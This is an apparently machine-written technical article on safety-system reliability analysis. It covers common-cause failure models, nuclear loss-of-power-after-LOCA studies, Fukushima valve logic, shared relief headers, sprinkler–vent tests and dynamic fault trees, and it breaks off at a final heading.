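Analysts can draw a shared transmitter or power supply in a fault tree, but two valves may also fail together because of a bad batch of seals, dirty fluid, or a fitter who makes the same mistake twice. There are too many such causes to draw individually, and the analyst will not think of all of them. A common-cause model represents them all with a single probability based on past failures.

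The simplest model uses a beta factor, β, which is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause affecting every similar component in the group. Take two valves, either of which can stop the flow, each with a PFD of 0.01 and a β of 0.1. The shared causes then have a probability of 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001, and each valve has a probability of 0.009 of failing for reasons of its own. If Q is the PFD of one valve,

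P(both fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)² = 0.001 + 0.000081

or about 0.0011. Multiplying the PFDs gives 0.0001, which is about eleven times too low. The shared causes make up more than 90 per cent of the total, so the most important number in the calculation is β, and not the valves' own reliability record.

In the fault tree, the common-cause failure is a basic event that appears under both valves, and the Boolean step reduces it to a cut set of its own, as it did for the transmitter. Analysts could instead place the event once, near the top of the tree, but Cross and Youngblood prefer to repeat it because the model then stays correct when another fault tree reuses part of the logic.

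Leaving out the common-cause event can matter more than all the other details of a model. Jahanian's example, which is meant to teach the arithmetic, includes no common-cause failures. If its two identical valves had a β of 0.1, the probability that the shutdown is unavailable would be about 0.0007, roughly fifteen times the published figure.

### Groups of three or more

The beta factor model assumes that a shared cause disables the whole group. Adding a third valve lowers the probability that all of them fail only from 0.00108 to 0.00100, because the model assumes that a bad batch of seals affects all three, although in practice it might affect only two.

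The multiple-Greek-letter model allows for this by adding parameters. For three valves, β becomes the fraction of a valve's failures whose cause also disables at least one other valve, and γ is the fraction of those shared failures that disable all three. A group of four needs a further parameter, δ. With three valves, the probabilities are

- (1 − β)Q that a given valve fails from a cause that affects it alone
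- ½β(1 − γ)Q that one cause disables a given pair and spares the third valve
- βγQ that one cause disables all three

The factor of one-half is included because each valve belongs to two pairs. If γ is 1, the model reduces to the beta-factor model. The table uses a PFD of 0.01 and a β of 0.1, and the last row also uses a γ of 0.5.

| Model | At least two of the three valves fail | All three valves fail |
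|---|---|---|
| Multiplying | 0.0003 | 0.000001 |
| Beta factor | 0.0012 | 0.0010 |
| Multiple Greek letters | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |

Compared with the fuller model, the beta-factor model overestimates the probability of failure if one working valve is enough to stop the flow, but slightly underestimates it if the plant needs two. The simpler model is therefore not always conservative.

The alpha-factor model makes a similar distinction but counts events instead of failed components. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, define it for a group of m components as

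αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

where nₖ is the number of events in which exactly k components failed from the same cause. Suppose the records for pairs of valves contain 100 events, of which 95 disabled one valve and five disabled both. Then α₂ is 0.05. The beta factor for the same records is 10 failed valves out of 105, or about 0.095, so an analyst who confused the two would be wrong by a factor of almost two. The attraction of alpha factors is that analysts can calculate them directly from a list of events.

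### How good the data are

Idaho National Laboratory maintains a database of common-cause failures at US nuclear plants for the NRC. The laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* lists the database's sources as the reports that plant owners send to the NRC and two collections of equipment failure reports. The 2020 update uses the most recent 15 years of data. According to Schroeder's *Common Cause Failure Data and Alpha Factor Modeling* (2015), a coder searches the records for candidate events.

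Coders also have to judge partial failures. *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates* (Degonish, 2026) lists a maintenance error that affected a group of five diesel generators. One failed, and the coders rated the damage to each of the other four at 0.1 on a scale where 1 is complete failure. When analysts convert the event to a group of two generators, it counts as 0.046 of a joint failure.

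Some estimates depend on very few events. For generators that fail to start, Degonish counts one joint failure and about 145 independent ones. Based on these records alone, α₂ would be about 0.0068. Analysts combine the records with a starting estimate based on many types of equipment, which raises α₂ to 0.0087. One more joint failure would have raised this combined estimate to about 0.0145.

The result also depends on how plants test their generators. If technicians test both generators of a pair together, each round gives them one chance to find a shared fault. If they test the generators at different times, and check the second whenever the first fails, each round gives them two chances, because either test can reveal the fault. Records from separate tests will therefore contain relatively more joint failures for the same underlying risk. The database does not generally record which kind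 of testing revealed an event.

Degonish calculated the probability that a shared cause stops both generators from starting under four combinations of assumptions about testing. The published answers range from 1.27 to 3.22 in 100,000. Two of them appear to omit a factor of two from Degonish's own formula, and restoring it gives a range of about 1.9 to 3.8 in 100,000. Assumptions about testing can therefore double the answer. But multiplying the generators' individual failure probabilities gives only 0.5 in 100,000, so even a rough common-cause estimate is much better than none.

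Ma and colleagues report that common-cause events fell from 164 in five years (1997–2001) to 13 in four years (2017–2020), or from about 33 a year to three. They expect this improvement to make future estimates increasingly difficult because there are fewer failures to analyze, and they think the method may have to change.

Analysts can also split the data by cause, which leaves fewer events in each group. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, α₂ is 0.0107 overall but 0.0347 when the cause is environmental, such as extreme heat or debris. Estimates by cause are useful to an investigator who already knows why one pump failed. However, they mix different kinds of equipment, and Ma and colleagues currently prefer estimates based on the type of component.

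All these figures describe redundant equipment in nuclear plants, such as two pumps or two generators doing the same job. An analyst cannot use them to find how often a sticky polymer will disable both a chemical reactor's trip and its relief valve, which depends on the polymer and how often the site cleans the vessel.

### Partly dependent safeguards in process plants

Several process-safety engineers think LOPA wastes information because it gives no credit to a partly dependent safeguard. In *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis*, Jin and Summers (2016) use a long-distance gas pipeline to compare layers that share a component, fully independent layers, and "pseudo-independent" layers, which have separate components but can fail from a common cause. Solving the event tree and fault trees together credits each layer with the risk reduction it provides.

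AIChE's *Supporting LOPA with Fault Tree Analysis* (2024) makes the same argument with a spherical butane tank, where one pair of level transmitters serves the ordinary controls, the alarms and the automatic trip. A fault tree lets the analyst credit these shared instruments. The pipeline and the tank are each a single design, so they demonstrate the method but don't show how much credit a shared safeguard should usually get.

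A shared component also limits how much the safeguards can reduce risk together. *Optimal SIL Allocation to the Safety Functions Implemented over Layers of Protection* (Alijagic, 2025) describes two layers that use the same logic unit. One isolates a gas leak and shuts off electrical equipment that could ignite it, and the other releases pressure and starts the fire pumps. If the shared components have a PFD of 0.001, the two layers together cannot reduce the risk by more than a factor of 1,000, however good their other parts are. The reactor's transmitter sets a similar limit. Even a perfect operator and perfect trip valves would only reduce the joint failure probability from 0.0120 to 0.0100, so the owner should improve the transmitter first.

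Stack (2009), in *Evaluating non‐independent protection layers*, used fault trees to show that a control system and a safety system that share instruments and valves can perform better than two systems with dedicated ones. Buying a second transmitter so that each safeguard has its own may therefore not help. The reactor example shows how sharing could be better.

Suppose the two transmitters have a β of 0.1. With one dedicated to each safeguard, the probability that the alarm and the trip both fail is about 0.0041. Suppose instead that both transmitters feed both safeguards, and either reading is enough to set off the alarm and the trip. Sharing the transmitters this way lowers the joint failure probability to about 0.0031, because one faulty transmitter no longer disables either safeguard.

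This advantage disappears if the extra wiring or logic needed for sharing has a probability of just over 0.001 of disabling both safeguards. Sharing will also cause more false trips, because a high reading from either transmitter is enough to trigger one. Stack argues that a site can manage the maintenance and operating problems of linked systems well enough to keep the advantage.

Others prefer strict separation, although Kazarians and Busby (2018), in *Use of Simplified Risk Assessment Methodology in the Process Industry*, find that independence is one of the hardest criteria to demonstrate and the one LOPA teams discuss most. ABB, which makes control equipment, reads the international standards as assuming that control and safety systems are completely independent, partly to avoid common-cause faults. It gives the example of miscalibration. Separate wiring would not prevent this, but using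 different instruments and technicians might.

A reviewer can check separation on a drawing, which is a practical advantage. To accept the shared design, the reviewer would have to believe that the connection fails less than once in a thousand demands, and few sites will have the records to prove it. If a safeguard shares an instrument with the ordinary controls, a false reading can also start the accident as well as disable the response, as happened with the fuel depot's gauge. The strict rule therefore makes sense for a quick study. A site that wants credit for shared instruments should produce the linked fault trees, with evidence for the failure probability of every shared part.

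### Order, delay and changed conditions

An ordinary fault tree is static, so it represents which failures have happened but not when. Suppose a switch starts a standby pump when the main pump stops. If the switch fails before the main pump stops, the standby pump never starts, but if it fails an hour afterwards, the standby pump is already running and may keep running. An AND gate treats both sequences as the same combination of failures, and analysts need dynamic fault trees to distinguish them.

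Delay causes a similar problem. The operator's failure probability of 0.1 is based on having a certain amount of time to respond. If starting the standby pump takes ten minutes and a fast runaway allows only five, the operator will always be too late. The analyst can give fast and slow runaways separate branches, each with its own probabilities. This becomes unwieldy when the time available also depends on when an earlier safeguard acted.

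Changes in physical conditions are the hardest to represent. Cross and Youngblood note that logic models depend on success criteria, which define what counts as a safeguard working and come from physical analysis. For the reactor's relief valve, someone had to decide how large a vent is enough, and for what mixture. Cross and Youngblood's classification of dependencies includes a component whose load increases when another component fails, but the relief valve's load can increase when the trip works.

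In a static tree, the relief valve's failure probability stays at 0.01 whether or not the trip has added solvent. The analyst could add a basic event called "vent too small for the mixture" to the branch on which the trip acts, but could not get its probability from records of valve failures. To estimate this probability, the analyst has to calculate how the liquid level, temperature and pressure change after the solvent enters the vessel.

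## When one safeguard's response changes the conditions for another

An analyst can calculate what the solvent does to the relief valve only after somebody has noticed that a successful trip might be a problem. It helps to know what kinds of effect to look for. A safeguard's triggered response is what it does once something activates it, such as shutting a valve or starting a pump. This response can disturb another safeguard by four main routes:

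- It brings the next demand forward or puts it off.
- It changes what a sensor detects, so that the other safeguard acts at the wrong time or not at all.
- It uses a resource that both safeguards need, such as electrical power or room in a pipe.
- It puts equipment into a state that the designers of the other safeguard did not plan for.

The NRC's A-17 programme classified interactions by how an effect spreads, for example through a shared room, whereas these routes describe what the effect changes. One event can involve several routes. In the nuclear case below, emergency cooling can trigger a power failure and also leave the pumps hard to restart.

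### Emergency cooling that cuts off its own power

If a pipe breaks and a nuclear reactor loses coolant, electric pumps have to replace the water. The pumps normally run on off-site power from the grid, with emergency diesel generators in reserve. Designers made sure that a plant could survive a pipe break and a loss of off-site power together, but they assumed both would happen at the same moment. If they happen at different times, according to the NRC's *Issue 17*, the logic that connects the pumps to the diesels might do so properly, improperly or not at all.

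A pipe break and a power failure at the same moment are easier on the diesels than a delayed power failure, because the diesels start with no emergency pumps connected and then pick them up in stages. In 1989 the owner of the Surry plant in Virginia described a flaw that would appear only if the power failed some time after the pipe broke. According to the NRC's *Issue 171*, the agency warned other owners in 1993 and then learned that more plants might not respond properly to a delayed power failure. It made the problem a generic safety issue, meaning one that may affect many plants.

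*Evaluation of LOCA With Delayed Loop and Loop With Delayed LOCA Accident*, a 1997 study for the NRC by Martinez-Guridi, Samanta and colleagues, traces the sequence of events after a pipe breaks. A safety signal shuts down the reactor and starts the emergency cooling pumps on off-site power. The diesel generators also start, but they idle without being connected to anything. Several seconds later, or perhaps as many as 30, the plant's own generator disconnects from the grid. The grid loses a large source of power while the plant is drawing heavy current from it for the pumps, so the voltage at the plant falls.

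Relays monitor this voltage and disconnect the plant from the grid if it stays too low. At Surry, they do so after two seconds if the voltage is below 75 per cent of normal, or after seven seconds if it is between 75 and 90 per cent during an accident. The longer delay gives the voltage time to recover.

The power loss can also begin inside the plant. In many plants, the generator normally supplies the circuits that feed the safety equipment, and these circuits have to switch to an off-site source when the reactor shuts down. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 93-17, Revision 1* lists a failure to switch among the possible causes, along with a transformer that cannot carry the load.

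When a well-designed plant loses off-site power, it disconnects the pumps, a step called load shedding. The diesel generator's circuit breaker then closes, and a sequencer (a set of timers) restarts the pumps one after another. Restarting them all takes about a minute. After a large pipe break, the water level falls below the top of the core in about two minutes, so there is little time to correct a restart that goes wrong.

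### Restarting equipment that has only just stopped

The restart is harder than the original start because the equipment is no longer in its resting state. Martinez-Guridi and colleagues estimated how likely each problem is in a plant that is vulnerable to it. A plant has two duplicate sets of safety equipment, called trains, and the last column gives the chance that the second train fails if the first has failed.

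| State after the first start | What can go wrong on the diesel | First train | Second train, if the first fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the pumps are still connected because the plant did not shed them | The diesel has to start them together and trips on overload | 1 | 1 |
| The pump motors are still turning when the diesel connects | The diesel and a motor are out of step, and the surge of current wrecks the motor | 0.27 | 0.5 |
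| A pump's circuit breaker has only just opened | A protective circuit holds the breaker open | 0.1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| The sequencer is partway through its steps | Its timers lock up | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| A pump's outlet valve is open | The pump draws too much current and trips | 0.001 | 1 |

The 0.27 comes from an earlier calculation, and the other figures are engineering judgements. Where the records lacked information, the team often chose a cautious value. For example, the team assumed that any diesel forced to start all the pumps together would fail, although many are large enough that they might not.

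Surry had the problem in the first row. Its designers had not included a signal to shed the pumps, because none would be needed if a pipe broke and power failed at the same moment. The omission also made no difference if power failed within a few seconds of the break, before the first pumps had started, but if it failed more than about 30 seconds after the break, the diesel generator would have to pick up a large load all at once.

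A device that protects the circuit breakers can stop a safeguard from working. A breaker that receives signals to open and close at the same time could cycle rapidly and damage itself, so designers add an anti-pump circuit that locks it open. In the reports that Martinez-Guridi and colleagues reviewed, a signal to close would lock the breaker open if it arrived within about two to six seconds of a signal to open. At the four plants whose timing they checked, the signal to restart the pumps arrived after three to ten seconds. These ranges overlap, so a breaker with no fault could stay open and leave the pump off. To release the breaker, an operator would have to remove the closing signal or cut the breaker's control power, and operators were unlikely to know this.

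The figures for the second train are much higher than the beta factor of 0.1 in the earlier two-valve example. Both trains have the same design and receive the same signals within moments of each other, so a sequence that causes one to fail will often cause the other to fail too.

Even a successful restart takes time. In 1995 the owner of the Palo Verde plant in Arizona reported that the plant's pumps might start on off-site power, stop when the voltage sagged, and start again on the diesel generators. This would delay the cooling water by more than half a minute.

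### How often the power would fail

There were no records of pipe breaks from which to estimate the chance of a power failure afterwards, so Martinez-Guridi and colleagues used US plant records of automatic reactor shutdowns and emergency cooling starts from 1984 to 1993. Both events strain the electrical system in a similar way to a pipe break. For each type of reactor, they added the fraction of shutdowns that led to a power loss to the fraction of cooling starts that did.

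| | Pressurised-water reactors | Boiling-water reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic shutdowns | 1,804 | 813 |
| Power losses that followed | 7 | 3 |
| Emergency cooling starts | 100 | 18 |
| Power losses that followed | 1 | 1 |
| Estimated chance of power loss after a pipe break | 0.014 | 0.060 |
| 5th to 95th percentile | 0.0027 to 0.055 | 0.0045 to 0.25 |

If the power loss were unrelated to the pipe break, its chance of happening in the following 24 hours would be about 0.0002. The estimates are about 70 and 300 times higher. The estimate for boiling-water reactors is weak because most of it comes from one event at the River Bend plant, and the team acknowledged that the cooling pumps may not have caused that power loss. Without River Bend, the estimate falls to 0.0037, still nearly twenty times the chance of an unrelated loss.

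The timing of a power loss matters as much as its overall probability. Of the 11 events whose timing the team could estimate, eight involved a loss of power within about a minute, so the team put the chance that the loss interrupts the starting sequence at 0.73. For a pressurised-water reactor, this makes the chance of a power failure in the first minute about 0.01, compared with roughly one in seven million for an unrelated loss. The sample is small, and the plant reports gave a definite time for only five of the events, but no plausible timing error would account for so large a difference.

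The team considered a simultaneous pipe break and power loss so unlikely that it did not estimate the probability. The plants' designers had prepared for that case but overlooked the delay that occurs because the relays and the generator take time to act.

Risk studies had also largely neglected the loss of power after a pipe break. Martinez-Guridi and colleagues read the studies that owners of 20 plants had submitted to the NRC. Only the Susquehanna study discussed the problem, and it put the chance of power loss at 0.001 but did not include an event tree for it. Six others mentioned a power loss after a pipe break without examining its effects on the restart. All 20 studies modelled the reverse order, in which the power fails first and the reactor then loses coolant, for instance through a relief valve that sticks open.

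A group representing utilities objected to the NRC's 1993 warning because it could lead to costly plant modifications. The group also relied on the agency's resolution of Issue 17, which had made the same assumption of independence by treating a power loss after a pipe break as a random event.

### Why the NRC required no changes

The NRC's first estimate of the risk was alarming but very uncertain. Its staff multiplied the yearly frequency of coolant leaks by the chance of a power loss and by a 0.5 chance that the diesel would connect out of step and destroy the pumps. For Surry, the leak frequency was 0.016 a year. The staff could only place the chance of a power loss between 0.001 and 0.3, so core damage might occur anywhere from once in 400 years to once in 125,000 years. The staff gave the issue high priority in June 1995.

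Martinez-Guridi and colleagues found that the risk varied about a hundredfold among pressurised-water reactors, depending on their design. It was highest in plants that started all their pumps at once and did not disconnect them after a power loss, and lowest in plants that disconnected the pumps and restarted them in sequence. Boiling-water reactors had about a tenth of the risk, despite their higher estimated chance of a power loss, because many of them have cooling pumps that do not need mains electricity.

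The NRC resolved the issue in December 1998, according to its *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues*. It added no new requirements because the risk had turned out far lower than it first expected. Some of the reduction can be reproduced with the NRC's formula. Very small leaks made up more than four-fifths of Surry's leak frequency, but Martinez-Guridi and colleagues left them out because operators would have over three hours to restore the pumps. With those leaks removed and the chance of a power loss set at 0.014, the formula gives one core-damage accident in about 57,000 years.

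That is reassuring for the industry as a whole, but less so for the owner of a plant with the wrong combination of features. According to the same study, this kind of accident can be a dominant contributor to a plant's risk, but the study did not establish how many plants had each design. The NRC had guessed that no more than 10 to 20 per cent were in the worst condition. An owner could find out whether a plant has the wrong combination by checking its load shedding and breaker timing, a much smaller job than the plant-wide searches the NRC gave up on under A-17.

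The question came up again in a different form in 2006, when the NRC received an allegation about a power loss much later in an accident. The NRC's *Issue 201* says the emergency pumps would by then be recirculating spilled water from the sump. In some plants, a power loss would make the diesels start and load equipment automatically while the pumps were still set up to draw from the sump.

Reviewers who assessed the cooling system and the diesels separately would have concluded that the pumps start when the safety signal arrives, and that the diesels start promptly and can carry the pumps in sequence. Both conclusions could be true at a plant that would still lose its cooling if the power failed 30 seconds after the cooling started. To find the problem, a reviewer had to ask what every pump, breaker and timer would be doing at that moment.

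### A pipe-break safeguard that shut off the cooling

At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, one safeguard closed valves that another needed open. Unit 1 had two isolation condensers, which cool a reactor without pumps. Steam rises from the reactor into tubes that run through a tank of water, condenses there, and flows back by gravity. Because the tank is outside the containment building, a broken condenser pipe could let radioactive steam escape. Isolation logic therefore monitored the pipes and closed their valves if it detected signs of a break.

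The designers also had to decide what the logic should do if it lost control power and could no longer detect a break. They chose to have it close the valves, which is the safe response for a system whose only job is to contain a leak.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the plant's off-site power. The reactor shut down and the isolation condensers started automatically. They cooled the reactor so quickly that the operators stopped them and then ran one intermittently by opening and closing a valve by hand. The tsunami flooded the plant's electrical equipment less than an hour after the earthquake. As the direct-current supply to the isolation logic failed, the logic signalled the valves to close, just as it would if a pipe had broken.

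Some of the valve motors ran on alternating current, which was failing at about the same time. How far those valves moved depended on which supply failed first, and their exact positions remained uncertain. The control room had also lost its indicator lights, so the operators could not see that the logic had acted. Site managers still believed for hours that the condenser was cooling the reactor, but the core overheated and melted.

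The isolation logic explains only part of the failure. The operators had closed the valve they were using shortly before the tsunami arrived, so cooling had already stopped and somebody would have had to restart it. The logic made restarting it much harder, because reopening that valve would not be enough if others on the same pipe had closed.

Each safeguard looks well designed on its own. The condenser needs no pumps, so it should be ideal for a blackout, and the isolation logic moves to a safe state when it loses power. But these valves should close if the pipe breaks and open if the reactor needs cooling, so neither position is always safe. The NRC's A-17 work had already warned about automatic actions of this kind. A reviewer would have exposed the conflict by asking where each valve ends up when its power and its control power fail in either order.

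### Relief valves that share a pipe

At refineries and large chemical plants, many relief valves discharge into a flare header, a pipe that carries the gas to a flare to be burned. The header has limited capacity, so each valve that opens makes it harder for the others to discharge.

An ordinary relief valve has a disc held shut by a spring. The pressure in the vessel pushes the disc up, while the pressure in the header, called back pressure, pushes it down. Back pressure therefore makes a shut valve open at a higher vessel pressure. When the valve is open, back pressure reduces the flow and may make the disc slam repeatedly against its seat, which can damage the valve. For these reasons, designers commonly limit the back pressure that builds up during discharge to about 10 per cent of the pressure at which an ordinary valve opens.

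Suppose that four vessels have identical valves set to open at 10 bar above atmospheric pressure, and that one valve discharging alone raises the header to 0.3 bar above atmospheric. For gas flowing steadily through a long pipe to the open air, a reasonable approximation is

p² = 1 + 0.69n²

where p is the absolute pressure in the header near the valves, in bar, and n is the number of valves discharging equally. The 0.69 makes the formula match the pressure with one valve open.

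| Valves open | Header pressure above atmospheric, bar | Share of the 10 bar setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 9% |
| 3 | 1.7 | 17% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 25% |

At most two valves can discharge together within the 10 per cent limit. With three open, the fourth vessel would have to reach about 11.7 bar before its valve lifted, even though none of the four valves has failed.

Relief valves that discharge into a shared header can hinder one another through back pressure when several open together. Three opening at once would be extremely rare if the demands were unrelated, but a site-wide power cut or a loss of cooling water can raise the pressure in many vessels within minutes. The header has to be large enough for the worst event of this kind. Engineers can install a larger header or use balanced valves, which have a bellows that shields the disc from most of the back pressure.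 They may also count on automatic trips to keep some of the vessels from overpressurising. Each trip then helps protect other vessels too, because if it fails, the extra discharge into the header can hinder their relief valves.

An assessment of each valve on its own would compare its capacity with the needs of its vessel, and a fitter would confirm its opening pressure on a bench with the outlet open to the air. All four valves would pass both checks. LOPA's independence rules might not help either, because an analyst usually considers one vessel at a time, so the other three valves do not appear in the study. It is more useful to ask how many other valves will already be discharging when each one opens.

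### Sprinklers and smoke vents

Fire engineers argued for decades about whether sprinklers and roof vents work well together in warehouses. Heat near the ceiling triggers both. Each sprinkler has an element that releases water at a set temperature. A fusible link, made of two metal strips joined by solder, holds an automatic vent shut until the solder melts. An open vent might release the heat that the sprinklers need to operate, and the sprinklers might cool the gas before it could melt the solder.

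In the late 1990s, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Underwriters Laboratories and a group of industrial sponsors tested this with full-scale fires. McGrattan and Sheppard report 39 tests in a laboratory near Chicago in *Sprinkler, Vent, Draft Curtain Interaction*. In 34 of them, the team used a burner that sprayed heptane, a liquid fuel, which let them repeat the same fire with the vents open or shut. In the other five, they burned racks of plastic cups packed in cartons.

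The first 22 burner tests used one vent, measuring 1.2 by 2.4 metres, among 49 sprinklers in a ceiling 7.6 metres high. The remaining tests used five vents and a slightly higher ceiling. The sprinklers were three metres apart. They had a rated temperature of 74°C, as did the vent links in most tests. In many tests the team hung draft curtains, sheets of metal 1.8 metres deep that hold smoke under one part of the ceiling.

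Unless the fire was directly under a vent or very near one, the vents made no significant difference to when the sprinklers operated, how many operated, or how much material burned. In one pair of burner locations, the team compared fires with every vent open from the start and fires with none open. The average peak temperatures under the ceiling differed by only a few degrees, so the sprinklers received nearly the same heat either way.

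The vents did matter when the fire was directly underneath. The times below come from burner tests with the same growing fire and draft curtains in place.

| When the vent opened | Average time for the nearest four sprinklers to operate |
|---|---|
| 40 seconds, by hand | 1 minute 58 seconds |
| 1 minute 4 seconds, automatically | 1 minute 29 seconds |
| 1 minute 30 seconds, by hand | 1 minute 8 seconds |

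In the last test, the vent opened too late to affect the average, so that test shows roughly how quickly the sprinklers operate without an open vent. Opening the vent at 40 seconds delayed them by about 50 seconds, and automatic opening delayed them by about 20 seconds. In a similar comparison with the five-vent layout, the nearest two sprinklers operated only three seconds later when the vent above the fire opened automatically. A vent directly above the fire also reduced, by as much as half, the number of sprinklers that operated. Fewer sprinklers may be needed when some of the heat escapes through the roof, so this reduction is not necessarily bad.

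The sprinklers had a much larger effect on the vents. In the one test without sprinklers, a vent 8.6 metres from the fire opened after 4 minutes 48 seconds, when the gas near it was at about 170°C. In six tests with sprinklers and the same distance, the vent never opened. In one of these, the gas near the vent was only at about 90°C, which is above the rating of the vent's fusible link but apparently not hot enough to melt it through.

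Sprinklers could keep a vent shut even when it was directly above the fire. In one test with the cartons of cups, flames reached the vent after about 70 seconds and the first sprinkler operated at 100 seconds. The vent stayed shut for the whole 30 minutes, although another six metres away opened after about ten minutes. The team later found that the solder in the unopened vent's link had begun to melt. McGrattan and Sheppard could not tell whether the rising gas had carried water into the vent or the spray had cooled the smoke.

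The draft curtains caused the most damaging interference in the series. They trapped hot gas, which could double the number of sprinklers that operated. In one test with cartons stacked on both sides of a curtain, the curtain also delayed the sprinklers on the far side and blocked spray from the near side. The fire spread to dry cartons and consumed about 184 of them, nearly twice as many as in the other two tests with curtains. The first two sprinklers had operated early, at 67 and 72 seconds, so the protection would have rated highly in an assessment based on response time alone.

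These results apply to one type of sprinkler and one type of vent in a large open space with no wind. The smoke went into a space above the ceiling instead of the open air, so the team could not measure whether the vents improved visibility. The experiments are therefore better evidence on whether vents interfere with sprinklers than on whether a warehouse is better off with both.

Testing the vent alone would have confirmed that its link melts at the rated temperature, and testing the sprinklers alone would have shown that they control the fire. To find the interaction, an engineer has to ask how hot the vent's link will get after the first sprinkler operates. An engineer who then decides to open the vents earlier, by hand or with another kind of detector, also has to ask how the open vents will affect when the sprinklers operate. The vent opened by hand at 40 seconds worked as intended,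 but it caused the longest sprinkler delay in the table.

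## Modelling the order and timing of responses

A power failure 30 seconds after a pipe break could be worse than one that coincides with the break, but an ordinary event tree or fault tree may represent both cases identically. Analysts can often add timing with a short calculation that compares how long a safeguard takes to respond to a demand with how long the hazard takes to develop.

### A race between a safeguard and a hazard

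Suppose the reactor's runaway reaches the vessel's limit 8 minutes after the cooling fails, and the trip detects it at 2 minutes. The trip then has 6 minutes to get enough solvent into the vessel. Suppose this takes 2 minutes on average and the time follows an exponential distribution, which means that the chance of finishing in the next minute is the same however long the job has already taken. The probability that the trip is too late is

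P = e^(−6/2) ≈ 0.05

where e is about 2.718. Now suppose the operator has started the standby pump, and the cold water chills the wall beside the trip's sensor without slowing the reaction in the middle of the vessel. The sensor detects the runaway 3 minutes later than before, which leaves 3 minutes to act:

P = e^(−3/2) ≈ 0.22

The trip is now more than four times as likely to fail, although all its parts work as well as they did before.

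If the standby cooling delays detection by d minutes and also delays the runaway by h minutes, the general formula is

P = e^(−(6 + h − d)/2)

Only the difference between the two delays matters. If the cold water also gave the operator 3 more minutes before the vessel reached its limit, the probability would go back to 0.05. An analyst who measures the sensor's delay but not the cold water's effect on the reaction can't tell whether the standby pump raises or lowers the trip's reliability.

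The average response time is not enough to calculate the failure probability either. If the trip always took exactly 2 minutes, it would succeed in both cases. If it consisted of two consecutive steps, each with an exponentially distributed duration averaging 1 minute, the failure probabilities would be 0.017 and 0.20. All three versions have the same average, so the site needs records of its slowest responses, since those are the ones that arrive too late.

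### Splitting a branch of an event tree

A conventional event tree can include this effect. The analyst splits the tree according to whether the standby pump has started, then gives the trip a failure probability of 0.22 if it has and 0.05 if it has not. If the pump starts on 90 per cent of demands, the trip's overall failure probability is 0.9 × 0.22 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.20. The two trip probabilities are the conditional probabilities in the general formula for safeguards in series, and they differ because the time available differs between the branches.

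Two branches are enough if the delay is always about the same. If it can instead be anything from 0 to 6 minutes, with every value equally likely, the average is still 3 minutes. But the failure probability is 0.32 instead of 0.22, because long delays raise the probability more than short delays lower it. Three branches with delays of 1, 3 and 5 minutes give 0.30, so a slightly larger tree captures most of the difference.

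Event trees are awkward to use when the order of events can change. *Safety Graph* (2026), a paper on how attackers could exploit safety responses, says that the safeguards in an event tree have a fixed order and that experts prescribe their outcomes in advance. If the relief valve sometimes opens before the trip and sometimes after it, the analyst has to draw both orders and find a probability for each.

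### Fault trees with gates for order

Dynamic fault trees add gates that account for when failures happen. Dugan and colleagues introduced them in 1992, according to *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026). Software can convert them into the Markov models described below.

A priority-AND gate represents a failure that occurs only if the gate's inputs fail in a given order, such as a standby pump's switch failing before the main pump does. Suppose the switch and the main pump each fail at a constant rate of 0.1 a year, with no repairs. The chance that both fail within a year is about 0.0091. Since the rates are equal, the switch fails first in half of these cases, so the priority-AND gate gives a probability of about 0.0045.

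A spare gate represents a part that waits until another one fails. A cold spare cannot fail while waiting. If two pumps with the same failure rate of 0.1 a year both run from the start, the chance of losing both within a year is 0.0091. If one is a cold spare that always starts when needed, the chance falls to about 0.0047.

A functional-dependency gate connects a trigger, such as the loss of a power supply, to every part that stops working as a result. An ordinary fault tree can do much the same by repeating the power failure under each part, but a functional-dependency gate can also be combined with gates that depend on the order of failures. The result can be ambiguous if a power failure stops two pumps at the same instant, because the software needs a rule for whether this satisfies a priority-AND gate, which requires failures in a set order. Such rules differ subtly between variants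 of dynamic fault trees, so a reviewer has to know which ones the software applied.

These gates arrange failures in time but, like those of an ordinary fault tree, they do not calculate physical conditions.

### Markov models

In a Markov model, the analyst lists every state the system can be in and the rate at which it moves from one to another. This makes it easy to represent a part whose failure rate changes after another event.

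Suppose two pumps share a cooling load and each fails at a rate of 0.001 an hour. If one stops, the other has to do all the work and its failure rate rises to 0.01 an hour. The model has three states: both pumps running, one running and none running. The system leaves the first state at a rate a of 0.002 an hour, because either pump may fail, and the second at a rate b of 0.01 an hour. If nobody repairs a pump, the probability that both have failed after t hours is

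P = 1 − (b e^(−at) − a e^(−bt)) / (b − a)

After 24 hours, this is about 0.0052. An analyst who assumed the pumps failed independently at their normal rates would get 0.00056, about one-ninth as much.

Markov models have two main weaknesses. First, they can need many states, since 20 components that can each be working or failed give more than a million combinations. Second, their rates depend only on the current state and not on how long the system has been in it, which makes the times in the race exponential. That may suit random electronic faults, but it poorly describes a valve that always needs at least 30 seconds to open. Semi-Markov models relax this assumption. Veeramany and Pandey, in *Reliability Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems*, use one for a valve controller so that the time to its next output need not be exponential.

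Tolo and Andrews (2025), in *Modelling complexity in system safety*, keep the conventional trees and build small models only for groups of events that depend on one another, so analysts do not have to turn the whole plant into a Markov model. In the pump example, the small model gives the probability of each combination (both pumps failed, only one failed, or neither failed). Software uses these joint probabilities wherever the pumps appear in the fault tree and multiplies the probabilities of the remaining independent events as usual. Where times are not exponentially distributed, the small model can be a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places to represent changes of state.

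Tolo and Andrews argue that the conventional alternative results in an "unknown level of conservatism" because analysts make cautious assumptions without knowing how far these offset the dependencies they leave out. The paper explains how to include a dependency, but its examples are abstract trees without risk figures, so it does not establish how much difference a dependency usually makes in a plant. With the paper's method, analysts can check each case by building the small model and comparing its result with the one that assumes independence. If the two are close, they can drop the dependency.

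### Event trees that branch during a simulation

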